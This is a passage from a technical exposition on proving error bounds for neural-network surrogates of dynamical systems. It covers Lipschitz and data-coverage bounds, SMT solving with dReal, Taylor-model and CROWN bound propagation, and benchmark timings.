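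Bemporad's Proposition 3 deals with inexact searches of this kind. It assumes that f and N have Lipschitz constants, and says that for any tolerance τ > 0 there is a number of iterations T after which

E ≤ largest error found + τ.

The proof relies on DIRECT eventually testing points as close as desired to every point in the domain. Let K be a Lipschitz constant of the difference. At some stage DIRECT tests a state within τ/K of the worst one, so the error at the tested state is at least E − τ.

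The proposition shows that a large enough T exists, but it doesn't give a value for T. Bemporad's examples stop after at most 2,000 tests per search, and the proposition doesn't give a tolerance to add at that point. If 2,000 tests were evenly spaced over the pendulum's three-dimensional domain, there would be fewer than 13 along each axis, about half a radian apart in angle. DIRECT does not space its tests evenly, so some gaps may be wider.

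A proven value of K would supply a stopping rule. The error anywhere in a box is at most the error at its centre plus K times the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the box. The largest of these sums over all the boxes is a sound bound at any stage of the search. This is the grid bound with small boxes only where they are needed. In the x² example with K = 0.5, the seven tests above show that E is between 0.0617 and 0.0895. The search can stop once these limits are close enough.

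Bemporad acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the optimiser finding the true maximum. He adds that global optimisation scales poorly with dimension, which may limit the method to small problems unless a specialised optimiser is available.

### Bounds from data coverage

The grid argument can also determine how much training data to collect. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use it this way for a surrogate of a controller rather than a dynamics model. The original controller chooses each control input by solving an optimisation problem over the next several time steps, and the network imitates the resulting map from states to inputs. The original controller's design has to tolerate the network's error as a disturbance. The derivation of the bound would be the same for a dynamics model.

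Suppose the network's error is at most ε₀ on the training data, and every state is within r of a training state. If the controller and the network have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, the error at any state is at most ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)r. Alsmeier and colleagues choose the error bound first, then solve for r to find how closely to space the data.

Their main example is a chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. They set the error bound to 0.05, a tenth of the range of the control input, and allowed an error of 0.01 on the training data. With constants of 3.1531 for the controller and 3.5 for the network, every state had to be within about 0.006 of a training state. This took 6,417,883 training points, each of which requires solving the controller's optimisation problem. They measured an average of 21 milliseconds per solution, so generating the data would take about 37 hours on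 one processor thread.

The network's constant is a proven upper limit. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor. The product of these factors is a valid constant for the whole network, and the training procedure rescales the weights after every step to keep it below 3.5. The controller's constant is an estimate from slopes measured at 10,000 states. If the controller is steeper elsewhere, the spacing might be too wide.

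In the example, the trained network's largest error on the training data was 0.0014, much less than the permitted 0.01. This leaves some room for error in the estimate of the controller's constant. The bound of 0.05 still follows if the true constant is as high as 4.59, about 45% above the estimate, but the evidence doesn't establish the bound if the constant is any higher. The worst-case error is almost certainly above 0.0014.

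A predictive controller's behaviour can change abruptly when different constraints take effect, so the theorem also requires each state to have a close enough training point within the same region of regular behaviour. Alsmeier and colleagues note that dense coverage does not ensure this, since the regions can have any shape.

### Simulators that can only be run

Engineers can run some reference models but can't inspect them, such as a simulator supplied only in compiled form. Bemporad's search works on these too. But without a proven Lipschitz constant or similar property, no finite number of runs over a continuous domain gives a sound bound on the error.

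Suppose a surrogate agrees with a simulator to within 0.01 in a million runs. A different simulator could return the same outputs in all those runs and have a narrow spike of height 10 at a state nobody tested. Choosing each test from the results of the earlier ones doesn't help, because the two simulators return the same outputs and so lead to the same next test. A method that reports a bound of 0.01 from these runs would therefore report the same bound for the second simulator, where it is false.

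The exception is a domain small enough to test completely. A program with a single 32-bit input has about four billion possible input values, and testing them all is feasible with a fast simulator. But two such inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

With a proven Lipschitz constant, one run of f per box is enough to bound the error. Mathiesen and colleagues show that if f has Lipschitz constant L in a box, every output in the box differs from the output at the centre by at most L times the box's half-width. Because the network's formula is available, their verifier can compare the network with these limits over the whole box. They describe this method as conservative. For the x² example with two boxes, it gives a bound of 0.9375, which is even looser than the 0.875 from the three-point grid. Smaller boxes would tighten it.

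Other proven properties can replace the Lipschitz constant. If f never decreases as its input grows, then running the simulator at the two ends of an interval bounds every output between them. This works even for the square root near zero, where the Lipschitz method fails. As with a Lipschitz constant, though, someone has to prove the property from the simulator's equations or code, so the simulator can't be a complete black box.

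Estimating the constant from runs doesn't solve the problem, because the steepest slope found is only a lower bound on the true constant. In the x² example, the sampled differences at 0, 0.5 and 1 are all zero, so the estimated slope of the difference is also zero, and putting K = 0 into the formula gives an error bound of zero. A simulator with a sudden jump, such as when a valve opens or two bodies touch, may have no finite constant, yet runs on either side of the jump can produce a moderate estimate.

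Random runs can support a weaker, probabilistic guarantee without assuming smoothness. For example, if 459 independent random tests all stay within an ε chosen beforehand, then with 99% confidence ε holds for at least 99% of states drawn in the same way. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) uses a related method to bound how much an approximate controller's cost exceeds the optimum. With 165 samples per region of starting states, the bound holds with 99% confidence for at least 95% of states drawn from that region. Neither guarantee is enough for inflation, which needs the error bound to hold at every state the reference model visits. Wang and colleagues say that their probabilistic guarantee does not by itself establish stability, which requires a bound that holds for every state.

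## Proof by satisfiability solving

Testing states one at a time can't prove an error bound, but if the bound is false, at least one state breaks it. A verifier can therefore ask whether such a state exists:

is there an x in X with ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε?

If no such x exists, ε is a sound error bound. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can check this for all x at once. It takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and returns "sat" (satisfiable) if some values of the variables make the formula true, or "unsat" if none do.

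With the largest-component norm, the verifier can query each output separately, once for values that are too high by more than ε and once for values that are too low by more than ε. A model with two outputs needs four queries, which can run in parallel, and the bound holds if all four are unsat.

### How dReal searches a domain

Abate and colleagues used dReal, an SMT solver that accepts functions such as sines and exponentials as well as polynomials. It applies interval constraint propagation to whole boxes of states, pruning the parts of a box that can't contain a solution. When pruning stops making progress, dReal splits the box and repeats the process on each part.

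The x² example shows how pruning can prove a bound. Take ε = 0.07 and look for an x with N(x) − x² > 0.07. On the lower half of the domain, from 0 to 0.5, N(x) is 0.5x, so a solution must satisfy

0.5x > x² + 0.07.

Since x² is never negative, 0.5x must be more than 0.07, so x must be more than 0.14. Then x² is more than 0.0196, so 0.5x must be more than 0.0896, and x more than 0.1792. Since x is also at most 0.5, x² must be less than 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18, so x must be less than 0.4243.

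After six rounds of this, only the interval from 0.2550 to 0.2825 is left. In the seventh round the lower limit rises to 0.2701 and the upper limit falls to 0.2669. No number satisfies both, so the lower half contains no solution. The same steps rule out the upper half more slowly, and they also rule out the query with the opposite sign. So 0.07 is a sound bound for every x in the domain, and the proof does not test individual values of x.

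With ε = 0.06, pruning converges to the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 and cannot narrow it further, because every state in that interval is a solution. The solver then splits the interval until it has a box small enough to return.

### Why a false alarm doesn't make the bound unsound

No program can decide every formula that contains sines, so a solver for such formulas has to give something up. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, set out the compromise that dReal uses. The user chooses a small tolerance δ (unrelated to the disturbance size δ used earlier), and the solver returns one of two answers:

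- "unsat" means that the exact formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution after each condition is relaxed by δ.

Gao and colleagues prove that a program can always reach one of these answers if the variables have bounded ranges and the functions are computable to any precision.

For an error bound, relaxing the query means replacing ε with ε − δ. A δ-sat answer therefore shows only that some state has an error above ε − δ. Suppose δ is 0.001 in the x² example, where the worst-case error is 0.0625:

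| Proposed bound ε | Is it sound? | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0625 | No | δ-sat |
| From 0.0625 to just below 0.0635 | Yes | Either |
| 0.0635 or more | Yes | unsat |

In the middle row, δ-sat is a false alarm. For example, 0.063 is a sound bound, but the error at x = 0.25 is above 0.062, so the relaxed query has a solution. The user can check for a false alarm by evaluating f and N at the returned state. If the error there is no more than ε, the state is not a counterexample, and the user can try a slightly larger ε or a smaller δ.

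The definition rules out the opposite mistake, an unsat answer for a bound that is too small. If some state has an error above ε, the exact formula has a solution, so unsat would be wrong. The solver discards a box only when no state in it can satisfy the exact query, and it uses the tolerance only to decide when to stop and return a remaining box. The tolerance can therefore loosen the proven bound by up to δ, but can't make it unsound.

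A proof by satisfiability solving assumes that the solver's own arithmetic is correct. In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) describe a bug they found while building dReal. When rounding upwards, a standard C library of the time gave a value above 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592, although the true value is about −0.65. Errors like this can make a solver discard a box that contains a counterexample.

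Gao and colleagues addressed this by making the solver produce a proof that a separate program can check. Each discarded box becomes a small claim, such as that no x between 0 and 0.14 satisfies the query, and simple logical rules combine these claims into one about the whole domain. The proof's length grows in proportion to the number of search steps. The checker needs to confirm only basic facts about functions on small intervals. Gao and colleagues could not check all of their unsat answers this way, because some facts that are easy to establish numerically were hard to prove symbolically.

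### Training with counterexamples

When the solver rejects a bound, the state it returns is useful for training. Abate and colleagues build their surrogates in a loop, a method known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Sample states uniformly from the domain and compute f at each one.
2. Train the network by gradient descent to reduce its total error on the samples.
3. Choose ε. It can be a target set in advance, in which case training continues until every sample meets it. Otherwise, take the largest error on the samples and add a margin.
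4. Ask dReal for a state where the error exceeds ε.
5. If the answer is unsat, stop and return the network with ε. Otherwise, add the returned state and other points near it to the samples, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 includes a margin because a query at the largest sampled error would probably fail. A poor choice of ε wastes time but can't produce a false bound, since the loop ends successfully only after an unsat answer. A false alarm from dReal also causes only an unnecessary round of training.

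The loop may never succeed. A small network may be unable to reach the target with any weights, and gradient descent may fail to find good weights even when they exist.

Abate and colleagues report these times for their six main models:

| Model | State variables | ReLU units in each hidden layer | Training (s) | Certification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 10, 16 | 19 | 194 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 42 | 177 |
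| Exponential | 2 | 14, 14 | 27 | 278 |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 48 | 0.001 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 0.50 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12, 10 | 31 | 15 |

For the first three models, certification took 80% to 90% of the total time, which includes the later safety check. The water tank has only one state variable, and dReal certified its network almost instantly.

They also tested how much the result depends on the random starting weights. For three of the models, they ran the procedure from ten random seeds with an initial target of 0.5. After each success they reduced the target and tried again, until an attempt failed to finish within 300 seconds.

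| Model | ReLU units in each hidden layer | Runs that certified 0.5 or less | Mean final ε | Range of final ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.11 | 0.040–0.22 |
| Jet engine | 10, 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.077 | 0.040–0.17 |
| Jet engine | 15, 15 | 10 of 10 | 0.058 | 0.053–0.071 |
| Steam governor | 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.27 | 0.21–0.37 |
| Steam governor | 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.27 |
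| Exponential | 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.29 | 0.22–0.40 |
| Exponential | 20 | 9 of 10 | 0.19 | 0.13–0.22 |
| Exponential | 20, 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.071–0.22 |

The means exclude failed runs. Larger networks gave tighter bounds on average and failed less often. The bounds still varied with the seed, by a factor of more than five for the jet engine with ten units. All of these bounds are sound, so an unlucky seed gives a looser bound but not an invalid one. Each ε bounds the Euclidean length of the error, and therefore also the error in each output.

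The same experiment compares the networks with the meshes used in hybridization. For the jet engine, a mesh of 8 cells has an error bound of 1.33, while the ten-unit networks averaged 9 regions and a bound of 0.11. A mesh of 128 cells has a bound of 0.083. Part of the gap between the 8-cell mesh and the networks probably comes from how the bounds are calculated. The second-derivative formula for a mesh can give a bound well above the mesh's true error, whereas the solver checks the particular network. A mesh can reach any desired error if it has enough cells, but Abate and colleagues note that it would then be too large for their safety checker.

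### Models without a Lipschitz constant

The square root in the water tank's equation, dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, gets steeper without limit as the tank empties. Its slope is 5 at a level of 0.01 and 50 at 0.0001. On a domain that includes zero, no finite Lipschitz constant exists, so the grid bound doesn't apply. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid this for the same model by starting their domain at 0.1. In *Neural Abstractions*, the tank starts at a level between 0 and 0.01, so the domain has to include zero.

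Interval constraint propagation needs only a range for √x on each box, which it finds by evaluating √x at the ends of the box. For x between 0 and 0.0025, √x is between 0 and 0.05. The infinite slope of √x at zero does not affect this calculation.

The theory behind dReal doesn't need a Lipschitz constant either. Gao and colleagues use a grid argument much like the one for sampled errors to prove that their problem is decidable, but they choose the grid spacing from a modulus of continuity. This is a rule that gives, for any permitted change in the output, a change in the input small enough to keep the output within that limit. For the square root, inputs within 0.0001 of each other always have outputs within 0.01. Every computable function on a closed, bounded domain has such a rule. Computable functions are continuous, so the result doesn't cover a simulator whose output jumps.

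A ReLU network has a finite slope everywhere, but it can still closely approximate a function with an infinite slope. For example, a straight line that meets √x at 0 and at 0.04 differs from it by at most 0.05 in between, because √x is small there.

The other two non-Lipschitz models have two variables. In the first, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = √x, with x between 0 and 1, so the slope of √x is infinite at x = 0, on the edge of the domain. In the second, dx/dt = x² + y and dy/dt = ∛(x²) − x. The slope of dy/dt is infinite along the line x = 0, which runs through the middle of the domain.

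*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) repeated these experiments ten times per model with the same network sizes. The certified bounds were between 0.08 and 0.10 for the tank, between 0.10 and 0.14 for the first two-variable model, and between 0.11 and 0.13 for the second. For the two-variable models, each figure is the sum of separate bounds on the two outputs.

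### Why the proofs are expensive

Nonlinear arithmetic is one reason these proofs can be slow. Interval arithmetic finds the ranges of f and N separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x. For example, when x is between 0 and 0.5, x² and 0.5x each lie between 0 and 0.25, so interval arithmetic bounds their difference between −0.25 and 0.25. The true difference never exceeds 0.0625 in absolute value. Splitting the domain into smaller boxes tightens the bound, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

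A tighter ε also requires smaller boxes, because it leaves less room for overestimation. In the x² example, splitting without pruning would need boxes no wider than about 0.015 near x = 0.25 to prove a bound of 0.07, and about 0.002 to prove 0.0635.

The ReLU units also make more work for the solver, which has to consider each unit both on and off. In the x² surrogate only one unit switches within the domain, so one split at 0.5 was enough. The jet engine's network has 26 units, which gives 2²⁶ possible combinations, or about 67 million. Most of them never occur, and there were only 8 regions in its domain. But the solver has to rule out the rest, and any box that crosses a boundary between regions leaves at least one unit undecided.

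Edwards and colleagues also tried networks with sigmoid units, which follow a smooth S-shaped curve and so need no case splits. These networks reached slightly tighter bounds with fewer units, but they were not consistently faster to certify. On the first non-Lipschitz model, they took 1.6 seconds to certify on average, compared with 7.2 seconds for ReLU networks. On the second, they took 37 seconds, compared with 23. The networks and their bounds also differed, so these times don't isolate the effect of the case splits.

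After proving a bound over the whole domain, Edwards and colleagues use further queries to tighten it region by region. These queries involve no case splits, because N is linear within each region. If the solver can't prove a smaller bound for a region, the original bound still applies there.

In 2022, these computational demands limited the method to small networks and models with few variables, and Abate and colleagues named the solver as one of the two main obstacles to scaling. The following year, Edwards and colleagues certified a water-tank model with six variables and a network of 16 units. Certification took 323 seconds on average and 1,619 at most, excluding three runs that exceeded the overall limit of 1,800 seconds. Only one of the model's six equations is nonlinear, which makes it easier to certify than its size suggests. The bound was also loose, with errors in the six rates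 adding up to 1.30, or about 0.22 each, when five of those rates vary only between −1 and 0. Later methods have passed these limits on network size. Mathiesen and colleagues, for example, replaced f with local linear approximations so that the solver no longer had to handle nonlinear arithmetic.

### Certifying a value function

Researchers still use dReal for queries that involve more than a dynamics model and its surrogate. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) train a network to represent a reachable set directly. The network approximates a value function V, which assigns a number to each state x and time t. The reachable set consists of the states where V is zero or less.

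There is usually no formula for V, so the solver can't compare the network with it. But V is the solution of a known equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which relates its rate of change over time to its slope and the system's dynamics. Its values at the final time T are also known. Solanki and colleagues use dReal to prove two bounds. The network's error at the final time is at most ε₁, and its residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation, is at most ε₂ everywhere. They then prove that the network differs from V by at most

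ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

If the network's value at a state is greater than this total, V must be positive there, so the state is not in the reachable set. All the other states form a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set.

They tested the method on a double integrator, a system with a position, a velocity and a control input that sets the acceleration. The network had one hidden layer of 16 sine units. The first bound they tried, 0.30, took 1,367 seconds to certify. At 0.27, dReal found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After 181 seconds of further training near that counterexample, dReal certified 0.27 in 2,735 seconds. Certifying 0.243 for the same network took 5,537 seconds, about twice as long for a bound only 10% tighter. At 0.2187, dReal found another counterexample in 237 seconds, and further training could not bring even the sampled error below that value.

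Counterexamples were much quicker to find than proofs because a search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to eliminate every box. The final bound is fairly loose. The starting set is a disc of radius 0.71, where the squares of position and velocity add up to at most 0.5. Raising that limit by 0.243 would increase the radius to 0.86. Solanki and colleagues say that dReal limits the size of network they can use, since each added layer or unit makes the formulas more complex.

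## Proof by interval and Taylor bounds on small regions

dReal searches the full nonlinear formula for a violation of the error bound, which becomes slow as networks grow. Another approach is to divide the domain into boxes and calculate limits on the difference f(x) − N(x) in each one. The largest limit over all the boxes is a sound error bound for the whole domain. The number of boxes needed depends on how tightly a verifier can enclose the difference in a box of a given size.

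### Interval arithmetic and the shared input

The simplest enclosure computes the ranges of f and N on the same box and subtracts one from the other. In the x² example, both functions range from 0 to 1 over the whole domain. The difference could then be as low as 0 − 1 = −1 or as high as 1 − 0 = 1, so the error bound is 1, whereas the actual worst-case error is 1/16.

As in dReal's proofs, the bound is loose because the subtraction doesn't account for both functions having the same x. A difference of −1 would require x to be 0 in one function and 1 in the other. This is called the dependency problem.

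Smaller boxes tighten the bound. With eight equal boxes, the worst one runs from 0.75 to 0.875. On that box, x² is between 0.5625 and 0.7656, and N is between 0.625 and 0.8125. The lowest possible difference is 0.5625 − 0.8125 = −0.25, so the bound is 0.25, four times the true error of 1/16. The excess over 1/16 is 1.5 times the width of a box, because N has a slope of 1.5 there. Bringing the bound to within 0.001 of 1/16 would take 1,500 boxes.

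The same loss can occur inside f. The steam governor model contains the product sin(x)cos(x), with x between −1 and 1. The sine is between −0.84 and 0.84 and the cosine is between 0.54 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the product between −0.84 and 0.84. Mathiesen and colleagues rewrite the product as sin(2x)/2, where x appears only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of −0.5 to 0.5.

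### Taylor models

A first-order Taylor model keeps x in the calculation for longer. It replaces f on a box with the tangent at the box's centre c, plus an interval that contains the remainder, which is the gap between f and the tangent. For x² the remainder is exactly (x − c)²:

x² = c² + 2c(x − c) + (x − c)².

The lower half of the domain runs from 0 to 0.5, so its midpoint is c = 0.25. The tangent there is 0.5x − 0.0625, and the remainder is between 0 and 0.0625. The surrogate on this piece is 0.5x, so subtracting it cancels the 0.5x in the tangent and leaves −0.0625 plus the remainder. The difference is therefore between −0.0625 and 0.

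On the upper half, where c = 0.75, the tangent is 1.5x − 0.5625 and the surrogate is 1.5x − 0.5. The 1.5x terms cancel, and the difference is again between −0.0625 and 0. Two pieces therefore give an error bound of exactly 1/16.

This result is partly luck, because the two pieces match the network's two regions and the tangents are parallel to the network. Other numbers of equal pieces give these bounds:

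| Pieces | Interval arithmetic | Taylor model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.0781 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.0664 |
| 16 | 0.1563 | 0.0635 |

Four pieces give a looser Taylor bound than two because the largest error, at x = 0.25, is now at the edge of a piece, where the tangent is farthest from the curve. A verifier can keep the tighter of the old and new bounds. From four pieces on, the Taylor bound exceeds the worst-case error by h², where h is half the width of a piece. Halving each piece therefore divides the Taylor excess by four, but only halves the interval excess. Sixteen pieces bring the Taylor bound within 0.001 of the worst-case error.

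For functions other than x², a verifier needs a bound on the remainder. If the second derivative is at most M in absolute value on a one-dimensional box, the remainder is at most Mh²/2 in absolute value. For x² on half the domain, M = 2 and h = 0.25, so the remainder is between −0.0625 and 0.0625, which would double the error bound to 0.125. The exact result is tighter because it also uses the convexity of x². The graph of a convex function is never below its tangent, so the remainder is never negative.

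Mathiesen and colleagues apply this rule to each elementary function in a formula. If the function is convex or concave on a box, they bound the remainder by evaluating it at the two ends. They work from the inside out for nested functions, such as sin(exp(y³ + 1)) in the exponential model. The remainder of the combination is the inner remainder times the outer function's slope at the centre, plus the outer function's own remainder. They also use known ranges, such as −1 to 1 for a sine, to exclude impossible values.

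Measuring the gap at the ends works even for a square root near zero, where the second derivative is unbounded. On a box from 0 to 0.005, the tangent to √x at the centre is too high by at most 0.025, which occurs at x = 0. The tangent only needs a finite slope at the centre of the box, so in the second non-Lipschitz model the verifier has to split any box centred on the line x = 0, where the slope is infinite.

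### Certifying one box

The method of Mathiesen and colleagues combines these Taylor models with an exact analysis of the network. For each output on each box, it computes the tangent T(x) and the limits R_min and R_max of the remainder. It then searches the box for a state that satisfies either

T(x) + R_max − N(x) ≥ ε

or

N(x) − T(x) − R_min ≥ ε.

Since f(x) lies between T(x) + R_min and T(x) + R_max, any state where the error exceeds ε satisfies one of these inequalities. If neither has a solution for any output, ε is a sound error bound on the box.

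Both inequalities contain only linear functions and a ReLU network, so the solver doesn't need nonlinear arithmetic. Mathiesen and colleagues use Marabou, a neural network verifier that extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation, to handle ReLU units. Marabou is complete, meaning it either finds a solution or proves that none exists, so the looseness in the bound comes entirely from the Taylor remainder.

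The verifier splits a box if the remainder interval is wider than ε, which it can detect without running Marabou. It also splits a box if Marabou returns a state where the actual difference between f and N is at most ε. If the difference exceeds ε, the state is a real counterexample, and the verifier marks the box as uncertifiable.

For the x² surrogate with ε = 0.07, the remainder is 0.25 wide on the whole domain, so the verifier splits the domain in two. On each half, the remainder is only 0.0625 wide. The inequalities then reduce to 0 ≥ 0.07 and 0.0625 ≥ 0.07, which are both false, so the verifier proves the bound with two boxes.

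With ε = 0.06, the halves are too wide, so the verifier splits them again. On the box from 0 to 0.25, the second inequality has solutions from x = 0.1775 upwards. If Marabou returns 0.19, the actual error is 0.0589, which is below ε, so this is a false alarm and the verifier splits the box. If it returns 0.25, the error is 0.0625, so the bound is false.

### Choosing where to split

Boxes only need to be small where f curves. For the water tank, dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, the curve is sharpest when the tank is nearly empty. With ε = 0.097 and one starting box from 0.1 to 10, the width rule produces five boxes. The largest covers levels from 5.05 to 10, and the smallest from 0.1 to about 0.72. Marabou's false alarms may cause further splits.

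The verifier can split a box with several variables along any axis. It moves a small distance from the centre along each axis in turn, measures the gap between f and its tangent, and halves the box along the axis with the largest gap. This test can miss curvature that comes from a product. For f = xy, moving along x or y alone leaves no gap, but the gap grows when both change. A poor choice of axis wastes time but cannot make the bound unsound.

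The verifier also checks each output separately, which the largest-component norm allows. In the jet-engine model, one equation is dy/dt = 3x − y, which is linear and has no Taylor remainder, so one box is enough. The other equation contains x² and x³ but is linear in y, so it needs splits only along x. If the verifier checked both outputs together, it would have to recheck the linear equation on every small box.

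Each box can be checked independently, so many processes can work in parallel from a shared stack of unchecked boxes. Each process takes the top box and certifies it, marks it as uncertifiable, or splits it and puts the two halves on the stack. Taking the newest box first uses less memory than taking the oldest. For counterexample-guided training, Mathiesen and colleagues suggest ranking the boxes by error relative to volume instead, which is likely to find counterexamples sooner.

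### Results on known equations

Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 ReLU units for each of ten models, except that one network used a variant of ReLU that keeps a small slope below zero. They trained each network on about 205 million random states, with a loss that combined the average and largest errors in each batch. They then ran their verifier and dReal on the same desktop computer, with a one-hour limit.

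| Model | Inputs | Domain | ε | Their method (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.007 | 0.56 | 458.91 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | −3 to 3 | 0.165 | 0.35 | 234.52 |
| Jet engine | 2 | −1 to 1 for each | 0.012 | 19.27 | Over 3,600 |
| Exponential | 2 | −1 to 1 for each | 0.04 | 3.92 | Over 3,600 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 and −1 to 1 | 0.03 | 2.14 | Over 3,600 |
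| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | −1 to 1 for each | 0.02 | 11.93 | Over 3,600 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | −3 to 3 for each | 0.25 | 48.76 | Over 3,600 |
| Two-dimensional sine | 2 | −π to π for each | 0.02 | 69.06 | Over 3,600 |
| Steam governor | 3 | −1 to 1 for each | 0.06 | 69.47 | Over 3,600 |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | Not stated | Not stated | 94.51 | Over 3,600 |

The method certified the whole domain for every model. For the water tank, it was about 820 times faster than dReal, far more than parallel processing on a desktop computer could explain.

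The advantage was smaller on networks of the sizes Abate and colleagues used. For the jet engine's 26-unit network, with ε = 0.039, the new method took 4.35 seconds and dReal took 27.18 seconds. The two methods took the same time for the water tank and the first non-Lipschitz model.

The spacecraft result is harder to interpret. Without ε or the domain, we can't tell from the time of 94.51 seconds how hard the proof was, since a loose bound on a small domain would be easy to certify. The model has five state variables and two controls, the size and angle of the thrust, but its equations are simpler than you might expect from seven inputs. The rates of change of the orbital radius and the propellant mass are linear, the rate of change of the orbital angle depends on only two variables, and none of the rates depends on the orbital angle itself.

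### Certifying part of a domain

When a bound fails, dReal returns one counterexample and no information about the rest of the domain, whereas the box method can mark the failed box and continue checking the others. Mathiesen and colleagues used the box method this way on the network that predicts fifty future states, with ε = 0.1.

The reference model for this network is the pair of equations dx₁/dt = −0.05x₁ and dx₂/dt = x₁² − x₂, with both variables starting between −0.5 and 0.5. The equations have an exact solution, so the verifier could compare the network's predictions with a formula for the state at each time. The network uses a Koopman representation, which describes nonlinear motion as linear motion in more dimensions. One part of the network converts the starting state into a longer list of numbers, a matrix advances the list step by step, and another part converts each result back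 into a state.

The network's mean squared error was only 0.002, but the verifier found 29 violations in 163 seconds, all from two starting states. Each violation is a starting state paired with one output. The network has two outputs for each of the fifty times, so one badly predicted trajectory can produce many violations.

The verifier certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03% of the domain. At most 0.97% of starting states therefore have a larger error, and the true share may be lower because an uncertified box can also contain states where the prediction is accurate.

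A partial certificate gives more information than a random test that suggests the bound holds for 99% of states, because it identifies specific states where the bound is proven to hold. A control system can use the surrogate in the certified region and switch to the reference model elsewhere. Engineers can also retrain the network near the counterexamples, or prove a larger bound for the uncertified boxes and inflate the reachable set by that amount whenever it touches them.

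The certified part covers 99.03% of the domain's area, but a controlled system could spend most of its time in the uncertified part, so the surrogate is not necessarily reliable 99.03% of the time.

### Linear bound propagation

The usual remainder formula doesn't apply when the reference model is itself a ReLU network, because such a network has no second derivative where its units switch on or off. For this case, Mathiesen and colleagues use the original form of CROWN, a linear bound propagation method.

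CROWN encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output max(z, 0) is never above the line that joins (l, 0) to (u, u). It is also never below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the x² surrogate, the unit max(x − 0.5, 0) has an input between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper line is 0.5x, and with α = 0.5 the lower line is 0.5x − 0.25. Adding the network's other term, 0.5x, gives

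x − 0.25 ≤ N(x) ≤ x.

The function x² also lies between these two lines. Subtracting cancels the x, so the difference is between −0.25 and 0.25. Interval arithmetic gave a bound of 1 on the same box. With a slope of α = 0, the bound would be 0.5. A version called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

In a deep network, CROWN first finds the input range of every unit, which determines that unit's lines. It then starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, replacing each unit with its lines until only the network's inputs remain. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) contrasts this with interval bound propagation, which carries plain intervals forwards and gives looser bounds. The paper also describes ∂-CROWN, which bounds the same kind of residual that Solanki and colleagues bounded with dReal.

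CROWN bounds a network between two lines that can have different slopes, but some applications need a tangent with a remainder. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) gives a theorem for converting CROWN's lines into that form, for network models whose second derivatives are hard to bound.

Linear bounds can also replace the network solver. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verify networks that mark out a safe set of states for a controlled system. Their safety condition multiplies the network's slope by the system's rate of change, and this product isn't linear. They bound it using the fact that if a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀, a lower bound that is linear in a and b.

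### Splitting boxes or splitting units

If the bounds on a box are too loose to prove ε, a verifier can divide the problem and try again on each part, a method called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to divide it. The verifier can split the box of inputs, as in the Taylor method, or pick a ReLU unit that could be on or off and treat the two cases separately.

Splitting a unit helps only if the verifier also uses what the split implies about the inputs. In the x² surrogate, assuming that the unit is off makes N(x) = 0.5x. But if the verifier still uses the full range of x from 0 to 1, its bound on |x² − N(x)| is no better than 0.5. The unit is off only when x is at most 0.5, and adding that condition reduces the bound to 1/16. β-CROWN, another extension of CROWN, carries such conditions through the network as it calculates the bounds.

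Dynamics models usually have few inputs, which favours splitting the input region into smaller boxes. Smaller boxes reduce the Taylor remainder and leave fewer units undecided. Networks that process images have hundreds of inputs or more, so verifiers often split units instead.

### A large network as the reference model

Mathiesen and colleagues' largest test compared the two Lorenz networks. The reference network has 4,205,571 parameters in five layers of 1,024 units, and the surrogate has 66,947 parameters in five layers of 128. Both predict the state 0.02 time units later, and the domain is 60 units wide in each of its three variables. The researchers used CROWN to compute linear bounds on the large network and Marabou to compare those bounds with the small one.

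The run certified ε = 0.6 after 89 hours and 13 minutes. The verifier checked 3,504,327 boxes, averaging about 0.09 seconds each. Each split replaces one box with two, so roughly half of these boxes were in the final partition.

The result shows that the method can handle a reference model with millions of parameters, although the bound may be too loose for long predictions. An error of 0.6 is 1% of each variable's range, but one time unit contains fifty steps. If the surrogate neither stretched nor shrank the set, inflating it by this error at each step would move each side outwards by 30 in one time unit, half the width of the domain.

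### Comparing two networks layer by layer
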